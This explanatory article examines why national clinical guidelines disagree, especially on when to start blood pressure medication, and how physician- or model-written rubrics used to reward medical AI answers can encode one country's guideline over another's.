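# Conflicting national clinical guidelines and the rubrics used to reward medical AI answers

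## What are clinical guidelines, and how do they end up in an AI model's reward?

American and British guidelines disagree on whether a healthy 45-year-old should take medication if their blood pressure is still 134/84 mm Hg after six months of better diet and more exercise. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) recommend medication, while the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does not count this reading as hypertension and recommends lifestyle advice.

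Under American guidance until 2025, adults with a blood pressure of 130–139 over 80–89 and a low risk of heart disease could stay in that range without drugs. The revised guideline recommends medication if three to six months of lifestyle change fail to bring the reading below 130/80, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025). Low risk here means a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease under 7.5% on the PREVENT calculator. NICE confirms hypertension only when the clinic reading is 140/90 or higher and the average from home or daytime monitoring is 135/85 or higher. People below these thresholds get another measurement within five years, or sooner if they are close to them. NICE added the healthy-living advice in February 2026, according to its *Update information*.

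A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations on care from a public agency, a medical society or an international body. When two current guidelines conflict, meaning they give incompatible advice for the same patient, doctors usually follow the one their own country uses. But a language model answers people in many countries. Its developers train and test it on medical questions using rubrics, which are lists of scored criteria that are usually based on a guideline. A physician in Chicago and a physician in Leeds could therefore write competent rubrics that reward opposite answers to the question above.

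### Who issues guidelines, and who has to follow them

NICE is a public body at arm's length from ministers. Its entry on the British government's website, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, lists the Department of Health and Social Care as its sponsor. Independent committees of clinicians, health economists, patients and others write its recommendations. According to NICE's *Our charter*, they write mainly for front-line practitioners, but also for patients and the officials who decide which services to buy.

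The force of the advice depends on its type. Technology appraisals review a treatment's effectiveness and cost. When NICE recommends a treatment in one, the law requires the National Health Service to pay for it, normally within three months, according to NICE's *What is technology appraisal guidance?*. Clinical guidelines, including the one on blood pressure, create no such obligation. NICE expects doctors to consider them but accepts that doctors may have a good medical reason to depart from them.

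The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) covers less ground, advising primary care clinicians on screening, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms. The US health secretary appoints its 16 volunteer members, most of whom are practising clinicians, according to *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, a page from AHRQ, the federal agency that supports the panel's work. In its procedure manual, the USPSTF names people living in the United States as its target population and warns that its recommendations may not suit countries with markedly different disease patterns or health systems.

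The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025) notes that clinicians do not have to follow the panel's recommendations. But federal law requires most private health plans to cover any service the panel grades A or B at no charge to the patient. A downgrade from B to C can therefore end free coverage of a test even if doctors still think well of it.

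Control of the panel has become a political dispute. The Supreme Court affirmed the health secretary's authority over it in June 2025. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current secretary, removed its chair and vice chair in May 2026 and named eight new members that September, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026). The panel took up no recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026. Some members then objected that health department officials had edited a cervical cancer recommendation, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), which draws on Washington Post reporting. Officials told them the changes were editorial. AHRQ's page describes a body whose work needs no government approval, but that is now in question. The panel also has a backlog, including a draft on vitamin D and calcium that has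 been waiting since 2024.

The AHA is a health charity and the ACC a professional society of cardiologists. They issued the 2025 blood pressure guideline with 11 other American organisations and published it in their own journals, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). Neither can compel doctors or insurers to follow their guidelines, which work as professional norms that clinicians learn in training and hospitals may build into their own protocols. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC), an association of cardiologists and national cardiac societies, has much the same standing. It writes for clinicians in dozens of countries whose health systems differ considerably.

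The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Its guidelines are meant for health ministries as much as clinicians, and member states can adopt, adapt or ignore them. Countries without a strong guideline body of their own often base national policy on WHO advice.

### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

Most guideline bodies attach a rating to their advice. The most widely used system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which WHO uses and NICE draws on in its evidence reviews. GRADE separates two judgements that are easy to confuse.

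Certainty of evidence is the panel's confidence that the true effect of a treatment is close to the estimate from the studies. The panel rates it as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict one another, cover different patients from those in question or leave a wide margin of error, or if other studies appear to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

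A recommendation is either strong or conditional (some bodies call the latter "weak"). A strong recommendation means that nearly all informed patients would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would but a fair number would not. A panel decides the strength by weighing benefits against harms and considering what patients value and, often, cost. Two panels can therefore agree on the certainty of the evidence and still recommend different things.

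NICE shows strength through its choice of verb. It tells clinicians to "offer" drugs to adults with persistent stage 2 hypertension, and to "consider" drugs for adults under 60 with stage 1 hypertension and a ten-year risk below 10%. The USPSTF instead folds certainty and size of benefit into one letter:

| Certainty of net benefit | Substantial benefit | Moderate benefit | Small benefit | Zero or negative benefit |
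|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | B | C | D |
| Moderate | B | B | C | D |
| Low | I | I | I | I |

Grades A and B mean clinicians should offer the service. C means they should offer it selectively, based on professional judgement and the patient's preferences, and D means they should discourage it. An I statement means the evidence is insufficient to judge, which is not a recommendation against the service. The grade can vary by age within one topic. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of colorectal cancer screening, which has a B at ages 45 to 49, an A at 50 to 75 and a C after that. Financial cost does not affect the grade.

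### How a rubric turns an answer into a number

An answer usually either meets a rubric criterion or doesn't, so turning a guideline into a criterion can remove much of this nuance. For example, "offer" and "consider" can both become "recommends medication".

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. A group of 262 physicians with practice experience in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the model's next reply. Each criterion has its own number of points, which can be negative for harmful content. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes this weighting as a useful precedent. Another model, GPT-4.1 in the official version, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

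Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of the test, set out the scoring rule. For one conversation:

score = (total points of the criteria the answer meets) ÷ (total of all the positive points available)

The model's overall result is the mean of these scores across all conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

Suppose a physician who follows the ACC and AHA writes three criteria for grading answers about the 45-year-old with a reading of 134/84. The criteria and the following answers are invented for illustration. Answer A recommends medication along with continued diet and exercise. Answer B recommends diet, exercise and another measurement later, but not medication. Answer C describes the reading as fine and recommends nothing.

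| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends starting medication, since lifestyle change has not brought the reading below 130/80 | +7 | met | not met | not met |
| Advises continuing with diet and exercise | +3 | met | met | not met |
| Tells the person that the reading needs no further attention | −5 | not met | not met | met |
| **Score** | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.3 | −5/10 = −0.5 |

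A patient in Britain should get answer B, but it earns less than a third of the available points. A rubric writer who used NICE as the reference guideline (the one a criterion treats as correct) would give the seven points to advice against medication, and A and B would swap scores. Clipping does not correct this, because it applies only to the overall mean. A model that scored 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 on three questions would get 0.27.

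### How the number trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored higher. A score that comes from a rubric is called a rubric reward. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used rubric rewards to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 5,166 prompts, about 90% of them medical.

For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, grades each answer by marking every criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1). The answer's reward is the average of those marks, minus a penalty if the answer is too long. To calculate each answer's "advantage", the training program subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from the answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make the words in answers with a positive advantage slightly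 more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage slightly less likely, with a limit on how far a single step can go. Training went through the whole set of prompts three times.

Suppose the scores in the table above are the rewards, and that three of eight answers resemble A and earn 1.0 while five resemble B and earn 0.3. The mean is then 0.56 and the standard deviation 0.36. Each A-type answer gets an advantage of about +1.21 and each B-type answer about −0.72, so the update pushes the model towards recommending medication. If all eight answers had recommended medication, the seven points would have raised every reward equally and had no effect on the advantages, which depend only on differences within the group.

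The model does not see the rubric while it answers. *MedSonor*, a project that trains medical models to use clinical audio, for example, withholds the rubric, the reward and the current reference answer from the model. A threshold in the rubric, such as 130/80, affects the model only by changing which answers score well.

That pattern can change a model's answers a great deal. Zhu and colleagues' model rose from 6.3 to 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of the test, but only from 16.6 to 17.0 on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level exam questions. The comparison is rough because the two tests have different scales, but it suggests that the training changed what the model puts into an answer far more than how much medicine it knows. What goes into an answer includes which treatment to recommend.

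Other developers vary the details. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion is worth a whole number of points, as in HealthBench, and the grader marks it yes or no.

### How a guideline gets into a criterion

One way guidelines enter a rubric is through the memory of the physician who writes it. A HealthBench criterion, as Hisada and colleagues describe it, consists of a text, a number of points and a label for the quality it measures, such as accuracy or completeness. None of these records a source. A physician who writes "recommends medication at this reading" may be recalling a national guideline, a hospital protocol or something from medical school, and a later reader cannot tell which unless the wording reveals it. For example, some items used the AHA's blood pressure stages, which Hisada and colleagues had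 to replace with those of the Japanese hypertension society (JSH) for use in Japan. They call this localisation, which means rewriting a question and its rubric to fit another country's care rather than changing only the language.

A criterion can also come from a cited document. For the Japanese version, each proposed change came with a reason and cited a source such as a government agency, a medical society or a drug's package insert. A specialist physician then accepted the proposal, kept the plain translation, rewrote the item or deleted it. Such citations let a reviewer check a threshold against its source and make it easier to find the criteria to update when a guideline changes.

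Models increasingly do the drafting. GPT-5.5 used web search to find the Japanese sources and wrote the proposals. The specialists adopted its version for 80.7% of the criteria and wrote only 4.4% from scratch, so for most criteria the model in effect chose the reference guideline and a physician agreed.

Zhu and colleagues did not use physicians to draft the criteria. Three models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria from the question and any available reference material, and a fourth model keeps only those that all three support. This caution is reasonable because, as the researchers explain, the grader applies a wrong criterion to every answer to that question. Requiring agreement should catch a mistake by one model, but it protects less well against guideline conflicts, because all three models may have learned the same country's threshold from their training text.

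The model that drafts the rubric may never be given a guideline. In *MedSonor* (2026), it writes criteria from the conversation and a reference answer, and a second model removes those that are redundant or logically inverted. If the reference answer recommends medication at a blood pressure of 134/84, the reward can reflect the American threshold without anyone naming the guideline it came from.

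## Why do guideline bodies that read the same trials disagree?

Guidelines for the same disease often conflict, even within one country. Alper, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency of Recommendations for Evaluation and Management of Hypertension*, compared eight guidelines on high blood pressure, four of them American and one each from Britain, Canada, Australia and Europe. They split the advice into 71 questions, each specifying a type of patient, an intervention and an alternative. For each question, they coded whether each guideline recommended the intervention, recommended against it or made no recommendation for lack of evidence, and how strong any recommendation was.

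Two or more guidelines gave a clear answer to 68 of the questions. The answers agreed in direction and strength on 22 (32%), agreed only in direction on 18 (26%), and differed in direction on 28 (41%). Three members of Finland's hypertension guideline panel, who did not know the results, rated 48 of the questions as highly important. The guidelines differed in direction on 17 of those (35%). Some of the differences in direction are mild, such as when one body recommends a treatment and another finds too little evidence to say. But substantial inconsistency remained when the researchers left out the undecided answers, and no single guideline accounted for it.

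How often guidelines disagree varies by field. *Consistency of recommendations for pharmacotherapy of rheumatoid arthritis* reports that 14 guidelines agreed in direction on 17 of 18 drug questions, but in both direction and strength on only seven. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, reviewed 26 guidelines on preventing heart attacks and strokes. They found inconsistent advice on 80 of 124 clinical questions (65%), though the inconsistency was serious on only 11. They rated the methods of 21 of the 26 guidelines as very good, so careless work is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

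The reasons for disagreement are harder to count, and Alper and colleagues did not determine them. *Where Clinical Practice Guidelines Go Wrong*, which discusses their results, suggests that panels value outcomes differently, fill gaps with their best guesses and extend trial results to patients the trials did not cover. *The Systematic Guideline Review* found that nine of 35 recommendations for chronic heart failure were inconsistent across guidelines. One, on restricting salt and fluids, was based on expert opinion. For the other eight, the panels had evaluated the research findings differently.

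### How a panel gets from evidence to a recommendation

Many panels that use GRADE work through an evidence-to-decision framework, a structured list of the judgements needed to turn trial results into advice. *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages. The panel first formulates the question, including which patients, treatments and outcomes to consider and whose perspective to take. It then assesses the evidence against a list of criteria, of which there are 12 when the advice is for a whole population. Finally, it decides whether to recommend the treatment and how strongly.

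Two panels with identical evidence can make different recommendations because they disagree about facts, such as how many strokes a drug prevents in patients like theirs, or about values, such as how bad a major bleed is compared with a stroke. They may also face different local circumstances, such as the price of the drug or how common the disease is. In that case they may not really disagree, because each panel could accept the other's advice as right for the other's patients.

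| Stage or criterion | How two panels with identical evidence can part | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the question | One takes the perspective of a health service with a fixed budget, the other that of a single patient | Values |
| Priority of the problem | The disease is a leading killer in one country and rare in the other | Circumstances |
| Size of benefits; size of harms | The same percentage reduction in risk helps more people where the disease is common | Circumstances |
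| Certainty of the evidence on effects | One lowers its rating because the trial patients were unlike its own | Facts |
| How people value the outcomes; balance of benefits and harms | One gives bleeding more weight than the other does | Values |
| Resources required; certainty of the evidence on resources; cost-effectiveness | The drug costs more in one country, or one panel leaves cost out | Circumstances or values |
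| Equity, acceptability and feasibility | Only one country has enough clinics to monitor the treatment | Circumstances |
| Drawing the conclusion | One panel needs a majority, the other unanimity | Procedure |

Two guideline bodies can both use GRADE and still weigh different factors. Bodies do not always apply the whole list of criteria, and *Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks* (Meneses-Echavez, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2026) explains that they may merge or omit some if they report the choice. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a guide to a simplified version of the system, treats benefits, harms, certainty and patients' values as primary for advice to individuals. It treats cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary for such advice and most important in decisions for a population.

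Outsiders often cannot tell why guideline panels disagreed. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* (Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues, 2023) compared WHO's advice on chest imaging for COVID-19 patients with 22 other guidelines. Of 89 recommendations on the subject, only 44 addressed a question close enough to WHO's to compare. Eight of those matched WHO's in direction and strength, 28 differed only in strength, and eight differed in direction. The researchers could not find enough information about the panels' judgements to establish whether the panels had considered different factors, used different evidence or judged the same evidence differently.

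### Different evidence, or different readings of it

Guideline bodies often rely on different studies. *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?* (McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues, 2007) cites an analysis of 15 guidelines on type 2 diabetes in which only ten studies, under 1% of those cited, appeared in six or more of the guidelines. The most frequently cited study had no patients with type 2 diabetes. Earlier research also found that panels tend to over-represent studies from their own country.

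Different cut-off dates for literature searches explained little of the disagreement between three asthma guidelines from 2012. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations* (Gupta, Paolucci and colleagues, 2016) compared the Canadian guideline, the British one and that of the Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), which writes for all countries. The British search ended in December 2009 and GINA's in June 2012, but the vast majority of the studies cited by the three panels had appeared before December 2009, so all three could have found them.

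For patients whose asthma persists on a steroid inhaler, the British and GINA panels allowed a single combined inhaler for both daily control and quick relief at the next step of treatment. The Canadian panel found the evidence insufficient and kept that option for a later step. It cited seven studies that came out after the British search ended, but GINA's panel could have read those too. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the difference to how the panels selected, appraised and combined the studies. They thought cost and drug supply were unlikely causes, since the medicines were widely available and none of the guidelines explicitly considered cost.

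A panel also has to decide how far a trial's results extend beyond the people in it. McAlister and colleagues examined 231 cardiovascular treatment recommendations that cited randomised trials, and rated the evidence as high quality for only 105. The most common problem, in 64 of the other 126, was that the panel had extrapolated from a narrow group of trial patients. For instance, one panel recommended spironolactone for high blood pressure, citing a trial in people with advanced heart failure whose average blood pressure was normal. Another panel could reasonably decline to extend that trial's results to people with high blood pressure.

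Guideline bodies can grade the same evidence differently because they use different rating systems. Canada's heart failure guideline uses GRADE, while the European one uses a letter scale adapted from the American system, according to *Heart Failure Management in 2023*. Data from several randomised trials get the top level, A, on the European scale, but the same data might get a lower rating under GRADE.

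A strong recommendation therefore doesn't mean that other bodies agree. Some diabetes guidelines strongly recommend keeping HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, below 7.0%, and others recommend keeping it below 6.5%. Both groups cite high-quality evidence for their targets, according to *A comparative analysis and review of how national guidelines for chronic disease monitoring are made*.

### Which outcomes count

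Panels can agree on all of a trial's results but disagree about which ones matter. When bedaquiline was a new drug for tuberculosis that resists standard treatment, the evidence showed that it cleared the bacteria from more patients' samples. But deaths were more common among those who took it, by an estimated 10 per 100 patients, with a margin of error from 0 to 89. The drug looked like a clear advance if only cleared samples were counted, but the panel that Alonso-Coello and colleagues use as an example also counted deaths, and suggested bedaquiline only for patients with few other options.

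Cleared samples are a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. McAlister and colleagues marked down trial evidence for relying on surrogates in 59 of the 126 cases, making this their second most common reason.

In cancer screening, a panel may count deaths from the cancer or deaths from any cause. One cancer usually causes a small share of all deaths, so a trial can show a clear fall in deaths from that cancer but be too small to detect a change in deaths from any cause. A panel that also counts false alarms and the biopsies that follow them will find a smaller net benefit.

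Guidelines can also disagree because they define an outcome differently. Some asthma guidelines count each episode of daytime symptoms, while others count the days with symptoms, so three episodes in one day count as three under the first method and one under the second. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of medical records that applied the Canadian and GINA definitions of controlled asthma to the same patients. More than half of the patients who met at least one definition met only one.

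### How much weight a harm gets

Blood thinners prevent strokes but cause bleeding. A systematic review cited in the companion article on clinical guidelines (Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues, 2016) found that typical patients put about three times as much weight on avoiding a stroke as on avoiding a major gastrointestinal bleed. This ratio varied moderately between patients.

Suppose two panels agree that treating 1,000 people with a drug prevents 10 strokes and causes 20 major bleeds (the numbers are invented). Panel A counts a bleed as one third as bad as a stroke, in line with the review, and panel B counts it as two thirds as bad.

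| Per 1,000 people treated | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 10 | 10 |
| Major bleeds caused | 20 | 20 |
| Weight of one bleed, in strokes | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Harm, in strokes | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Net benefit, in strokes | +3.3 | −3.3 |
| **Recommendation** | **for** | **against** |

The net benefit is the number of strokes prevented minus the weighted number of bleeds. It reaches zero when a bleed counts as half a stroke, because the drug causes two bleeds for each stroke it prevents. If the drug prevented 40 strokes instead of 10, both panels would recommend it. Different weights therefore produce opposite advice mainly when benefits and harms are close. This may partly explain why the hypertension guidelines agreed on beta blockers after a recent heart attack but not on many other treatments.

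Panels seldom put a number on the weight they give each outcome. Guyatt's guide calls for them to state the values behind each recommendation, which would at least show readers which outcomes mattered more to the panel.

### Cost

NICE measures value for money as the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. If a new drug costs £600 more per patient than the old one and adds 0.01 QALYs, it costs £60,000 per QALY. A country that negotiated the extra cost down to £150 would pay £15,000 per QALY, so it would have a much better case for recommending the drug based on the same trial results.

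NICE considers cost because the National Health Service must fund all its treatments from a limited budget. A professional society is more likely to take the patient's perspective, in which only out-of-pocket cost matters. Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues illustrate the difference with newer blood thinners for people who already do well on warfarin, an older drug. A panel for a health service might restrict the newer drugs because they cost much more and improve health only slightly in this group. A panel advising well-insured patients might recommend them because they don't require frequent blood tests or dietary limits.

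Guideline bodies differ in whether they consider cost. The US Preventive Services Task Force leaves it out of its grades. Several European guidelines on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder draw largely on the same evidence, but only the British and Dutch ones took health economics into account, according to *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*.

PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of expensive cholesterol-lowering injections, show this effect. *A Comprehensive Review of the Latest Approaches to Managing Hypercholesterolemia*, a 2025 comparison, reports that the European and American guidelines supported them for very-high-risk patients whose cholesterol stayed above a set level on other drugs. NICE also approved them, but with strict eligibility rules and cost controls.

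### Local risk, supply and capacity

A treatment that cuts risk by a fixed percentage prevents more illness where the illness is common. If the drug in the example halves the risk of stroke, it prevents 10 strokes among 1,000 people who would otherwise have had 20, and 20 strokes among 1,000 people who would otherwise have had 40. With the same 20 bleeds, panel B's net benefit rises from −3.3 to +6.7, so it now recommends the drug while giving bleeding the same weight as before.

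Guideline bodies may assess different drugs because availability varies by country. Canada's guideline on irritable bowel syndrome assessed prucalopride, which American patients could not get at the time, while the American guideline assessed alosetron, which was unavailable in Canada. A health system's capacity to monitor patients can also change how much they gain from a new drug. Warfarin works best with regular blood tests and dose adjustments, so a newer anticoagulant offers less added benefit to patients who can easily get to a good clinic.

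Some bodies adapt another country's guideline without reviewing the trials again. *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline* describes how a team adapted American advice on rheumatoid arthritis for the Eastern Mediterranean. The team obtained the evidence files from the original reviewers, then built its own evidence-to-decision frameworks covering matters such as cost, patients' values and feasibility.

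### Who sits on the panel, and how it decides

The Canadian and American guidelines on irritable bowel syndrome also come close to a controlled experiment. Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues (2019) report in *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development* that the two panels received identical data, used GRADE, and met within a week of each other. Moayyedi was the methodologist for both and kept each panel's discussions secret from the other. The American panel consisted of ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian panel had six gastroenterologists, two general practitioners, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a patient and Moayyedi.

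The panels reached the same or similar conclusions on 14 statements and disagreed on one. The American panel conditionally recommended rifaximin, an antibiotic, for patients without constipation, while the Canadian panel made no recommendation either way. Both worried about the drug's modest benefit, its price and antibiotic resistance. But the Canadian panel's patient member also said that an antibiotic would suggest to people that they had an infection, and the general practitioners agreed, while nobody on the American panel raised this point.

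Conflict nearly disappeared when both countries used the same evidence and method. This suggests that much of the disagreement between other guidelines starts with how guideline bodies choose and appraise evidence, although the comparison covered only one disease and two neighbouring countries.

Specialists tend to favour the procedures they perform. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a review of 22 studies, which found that doctors who perform a procedure judge it appropriate in more situations than other panel members do. Gupta and colleagues mention similar findings for mammography, where guideline authors' specialty and publications predicted their advice. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* points out that this does not show which mix of members gives the best advice. The usual argument for mixed panels is that their members' biases may balance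 out.

Voting rules matter when members are split. The bedaquiline panel could not reach consensus on whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so it voted. Ten members voted yes, four voted no, and two abstained. Under a unanimity rule, the panel would have reached no verdict on the same evidence. The three asthma guidelines each used a different rule. GINA sought consensus across its full committee, the British sought unanimity in a small working group, and the Canadians took a majority vote of their full committee.

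Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which informal consensus produced vaguer statements on controversial points, because everyone on the panel had to be able to accept them. Informal consensus can also produce overconfidence. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* looked for strong recommendations that rested on weak evidence without good reason. In ACC and AHA guidelines, the rate was 56% under a consensus approach and 31% under an evidence-based one.

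### Most real conflicts mix facts, values and circumstances

Disagreements about facts, values and circumstances need different remedies. A better trial could settle how many bleeds a drug causes but not how bad a bleed is. For that, surveys can show what most patients think, and a doctor can ask the individual patient. If the panels differ only because of price or local risk, knowing where the patient lives is enough to choose between their recommendations.

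But readers can't tell from the recommendation alone which kind of disagreement produced it. In the example, panel A recommended the drug after estimating a net benefit of 3.3 strokes per 1,000. If it relied instead on a study that found 35 bleeds rather than 20, the net benefit would fall to −1.7. It would also be −1.7 if the panel kept its original estimate but advised a population with half the risk of stroke. If it weighed bleeds against strokes as panel B did, the net benefit would be −3.3. In all three cases the guideline would advise against the drug, and a rubric writer could copy the same criterion from it.

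Real conflicts are harder to sort because they usually have several causes. The rifaximin decision involved a fact (how well the drug works), a value (how much it matters what an antibiotic signals to patients) and circumstances (price and resistance). Oxman, Glasziou and Williams (2008) explain in *What should clinicians do when faced with conflicting recommendations?* that national guidelines on sore throat have differed over how common rheumatic fever is and how much preventing it is worth. They expect one or two reasons to dominate in most conflicts, so looking for the main one is still worthwhile.

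Some guidelines disagree for what Oxman and colleagues call non-valid reasons, as distinct from honest differences of judgement. These reasons include conflicts of interest, ignorance of relevant studies and neglect of outcomes that matter to patients. A panel that missed an important trial has made a mistake, and local prices or patient preferences do not make its advice a reasonable alternative.

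## At what blood pressure should treatment start?

For a healthy adult at low risk of heart attack or stroke, the American blood pressure guideline recommends drugs from 130/80 if lifestyle change fails. Four other widely used guidelines generally recommend them only from 140/90. None of the five recommends starting drugs below 130/80, and all support drugs for at least some people at 140/90, so the conflict is mostly about the range in between.

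### Five definitions, thresholds and targets

The table shows clinic readings in mm Hg. People at high risk include those with cardiovascular disease, diabetes, kidney disease or a high score on a risk calculator.

| Guideline | Hypertension starts at | Drugs if risk is low | Drugs if risk is high | Target on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA and ACC, 2025 | 130/80 | 140/90, or 130/80 after 3–6 months of lifestyle change | 130/80 | Below 130/80 |
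| ESC, 2024 | 140/90 | 140/90 | 130/80 after 3 months of lifestyle change | 120–129/70–79 if tolerated |
| NICE, 2019, revised 2026 | 140/90, plus 135/85 at home or on a daytime monitor | 140/90 ("consider", under age 60); 160/100 ("offer") | 140/90 ("discuss") | Below 140/90; below 150/90 from age 80 |
| WHO, 2021 | 140/90 | 140/90 | Systolic 130 | Below 140/90; systolic below 130 if risk is high |
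| Japanese Society of Hypertension (JSH), 2025 | 140/90 | 140/90 | 130/80 | Below 130/80 |

American and British guidelines define the stages of hypertension differently. The AHA and ACC's *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) defines stage 1 as 130 to 139 systolic (the upper number, when the heart contracts) or 80 to 89 diastolic (the lower number, when it relaxes), and starts stage 2 at 140/90. NICE starts stage 1 at 140/90 and stage 2 at 160/100. If a criterion rewards "recommends drugs for stage 2 hypertension", an American grader will therefore apply a threshold of 140/90 and a British grader will apply one of 160/100.

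A guideline with a higher threshold for starting treatment can also have a lower target. The ESC does not recommend drugs for a low-risk person at 138/84, but at 142/84 it recommends treating the same person to a systolic pressure of 120–129, which is lower than the general American target. The ESC explains that the threshold and the target are separate decisions.

NICE now tells clinicians to consider more frequent checks for anyone whose blood pressure is below its threshold of 140/90 "but still raised". The 2023 text of NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) suggested this only for people close to 140/90. Neither version defines where "raised" begins.

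### One patient under five guidelines

A hypothetical 52-year-old has no cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, a low ten-year risk on every calculator, and repeated clinic readings that average 134/84. The guidelines hardly conflict at the first appointment, because they all begin with lifestyle change and none recommends drugs yet. The patient then eats better and exercises more, but comes back six months later with the same readings.

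| Guideline | Label for 134/84 | Advice after six months |
|---|---|---|
| AHA and ACC | Stage 1 hypertension | Start a drug and continue with lifestyle change |
| ESC | Elevated blood pressure | Continue with lifestyle change and reassess yearly; doctor and patient may discuss a drug |
| NICE | Raised, but not hypertension | Healthy living and another measurement within five years, preferably sooner |
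| WHO | Below the threshold for hypertension | Healthy living, no drug |
| JSH | Elevated blood pressure | Continue with lifestyle change; drugs at this level are mainly for people at high risk |

The ESC says there is too little evidence on heart attacks and strokes to recommend drugs for low-risk people in this range. But it accepts that a doctor might discuss drugs with an individual patient if 6 to 12 months of lifestyle change have not worked. A rubric writer could not accurately summarize this position as either "recommends medication" or "advises against medication".

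If a test question gives the blood pressure reading but not the six months of effort, advice to improve diet and exercise first is correct under all five guidelines. The guidelines conflict when the question also mentions the six months.

### What SPRINT found, and in whom

Much of the support for lower blood pressure targets comes from the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT), an American trial of 9,361 people. Participants were at least 50, with a systolic pressure of 130 or more and high cardiovascular risk. The trial excluded people with diabetes or a previous stroke. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a systolic target of below 120 or below 140. After a year, the two groups averaged about 121 and 136.

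The investigators reported in 2015 that the lower target reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and related events from 2.19% of participants a year to 1.65%, or about five fewer people per 1,000 treated each year. Deaths from any cause also fell. But serious kidney injury affected 4.1% of the lower-target group during the trial, compared with 2.5% of the other group.

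Jones and colleagues treat SPRINT as strong evidence for lowering blood pressure in people at high risk, and point out that the benefit was similar in participants with and without existing cardiovascular disease. Britain's NICE committee was more doubtful. In *Rationale and impact*, it acknowledged some reduction in deaths and cardiovascular events, but also cited injuries from falls and kidney damage whose long-term effects were unclear. It noted that many participants already had cardiovascular disease or poor kidney function, and that they were on treatment before the trial began. It also worried that some had stopped certain medicines once they reached their target, which may have affected the results.

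These objections matter even more for the 52-year-old. SPRINT compared two targets, mostly in people already taking drugs, so it did not directly test whether to start a first drug at 134/84. The patient would have met the trial's age and systolic pressure requirements, but not its requirement for high cardiovascular risk.

The American panel also had newer evidence than NICE, whose last review of when to start drugs was in 2019. The panel searched the literature up to June 2024 and added some studies published as late as January 2025. One of the newer trials, ESPRIT, assigned 11,255 patients to a systolic target below 120 or below 140, and the lower target reduced cardiovascular events by 12%. Another, STEP, tested lower targets in people aged 60 to 80. Jones and colleagues report that STEP participants with a high predicted risk benefited, but those with a lower predicted risk did not.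 The newer trials therefore strengthen the case for treating high-risk people but do little to settle what to do for this patient.

### How the reading is taken

SPRINT measured participants' blood pressure with an automated device after they had rested alone. The NICE committee noted that this method is uncommon in British clinics and probably gives lower readings than routine care. The ESC estimates that a routine clinic reading may be 5 to 10 mm Hg higher than one taken by a standardised method.

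By that estimate, a routine systolic reading of 134 might correspond to one between 124 and 129 under research conditions, which is below the American threshold for hypertension. The patient could still qualify as stage 1 with a diastolic reading of 80. A doctor who applies the 130/80 threshold to a hurried clinic reading will treat some people whose pressure would have measured lower in the trials.

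Readings outside the clinic reduce this problem. NICE tells clinicians to offer ambulatory monitoring when a clinic reading is between 140/90 and 180/120. The patient wears a device that takes at least two readings an hour during the day, and the diagnosis depends on the average of at least 14 readings. Patients who cannot tolerate the device can measure their pressure at home, twice each morning and evening for at least four days, and discard the first day's results.

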